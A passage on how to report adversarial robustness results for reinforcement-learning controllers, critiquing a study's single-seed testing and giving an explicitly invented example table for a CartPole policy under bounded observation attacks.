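A count is useful only if readers know what the attacker was allowed to do and how hard the tester looked for a better attack. Haroon and colleagues report much of this, including the length of a step, the failure rate for each attacker and the spread over three trained attackers. But they tested only one controller for each setting, so the results don't show how much policies trained from different random starts would vary.

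The table is an invented report on a CartPole policy that contains the necessary information.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Failure condition | The pole falls before step 500 in at least 90% of episodes |
| Failure rate without an attack | 0% |
| Attack type | False observations at any steps the attacker chooses |
| Per-step bound | ε = 0.05 for each of the four inputs (ℓ∞), in the simulator's units |
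| Access | White-box, with a black-box attack as a check |
| Step length | 0.02 seconds, with no repeated actions |
| Start states | The same 50 starting positions for every policy |
| Damage curve, as the highest failure rate found | 0% with 3 attacked steps, 12% with 4, 44% with 5, 70% with 6, 92% with 7, 98% with 8 |
| Random timing | 2% failures with 7 attacked steps |
| Proven lower bound | 4, because an exhaustive search found no forced-action attack on up to 3 steps that made the pole fall |
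| Spread over training seeds | Ten policies from different random starts, with upper bounds from 5 to 11 and a median of 7 |

For this policy and these starting positions, k* is between 4 and 7. The failure rate is low when the attacked steps are chosen at random, so the attacker's choice of steps matters. The count varies enough between training seeds that a single policy with a count of 9 would not be enough to show that a new training method is an improvement.
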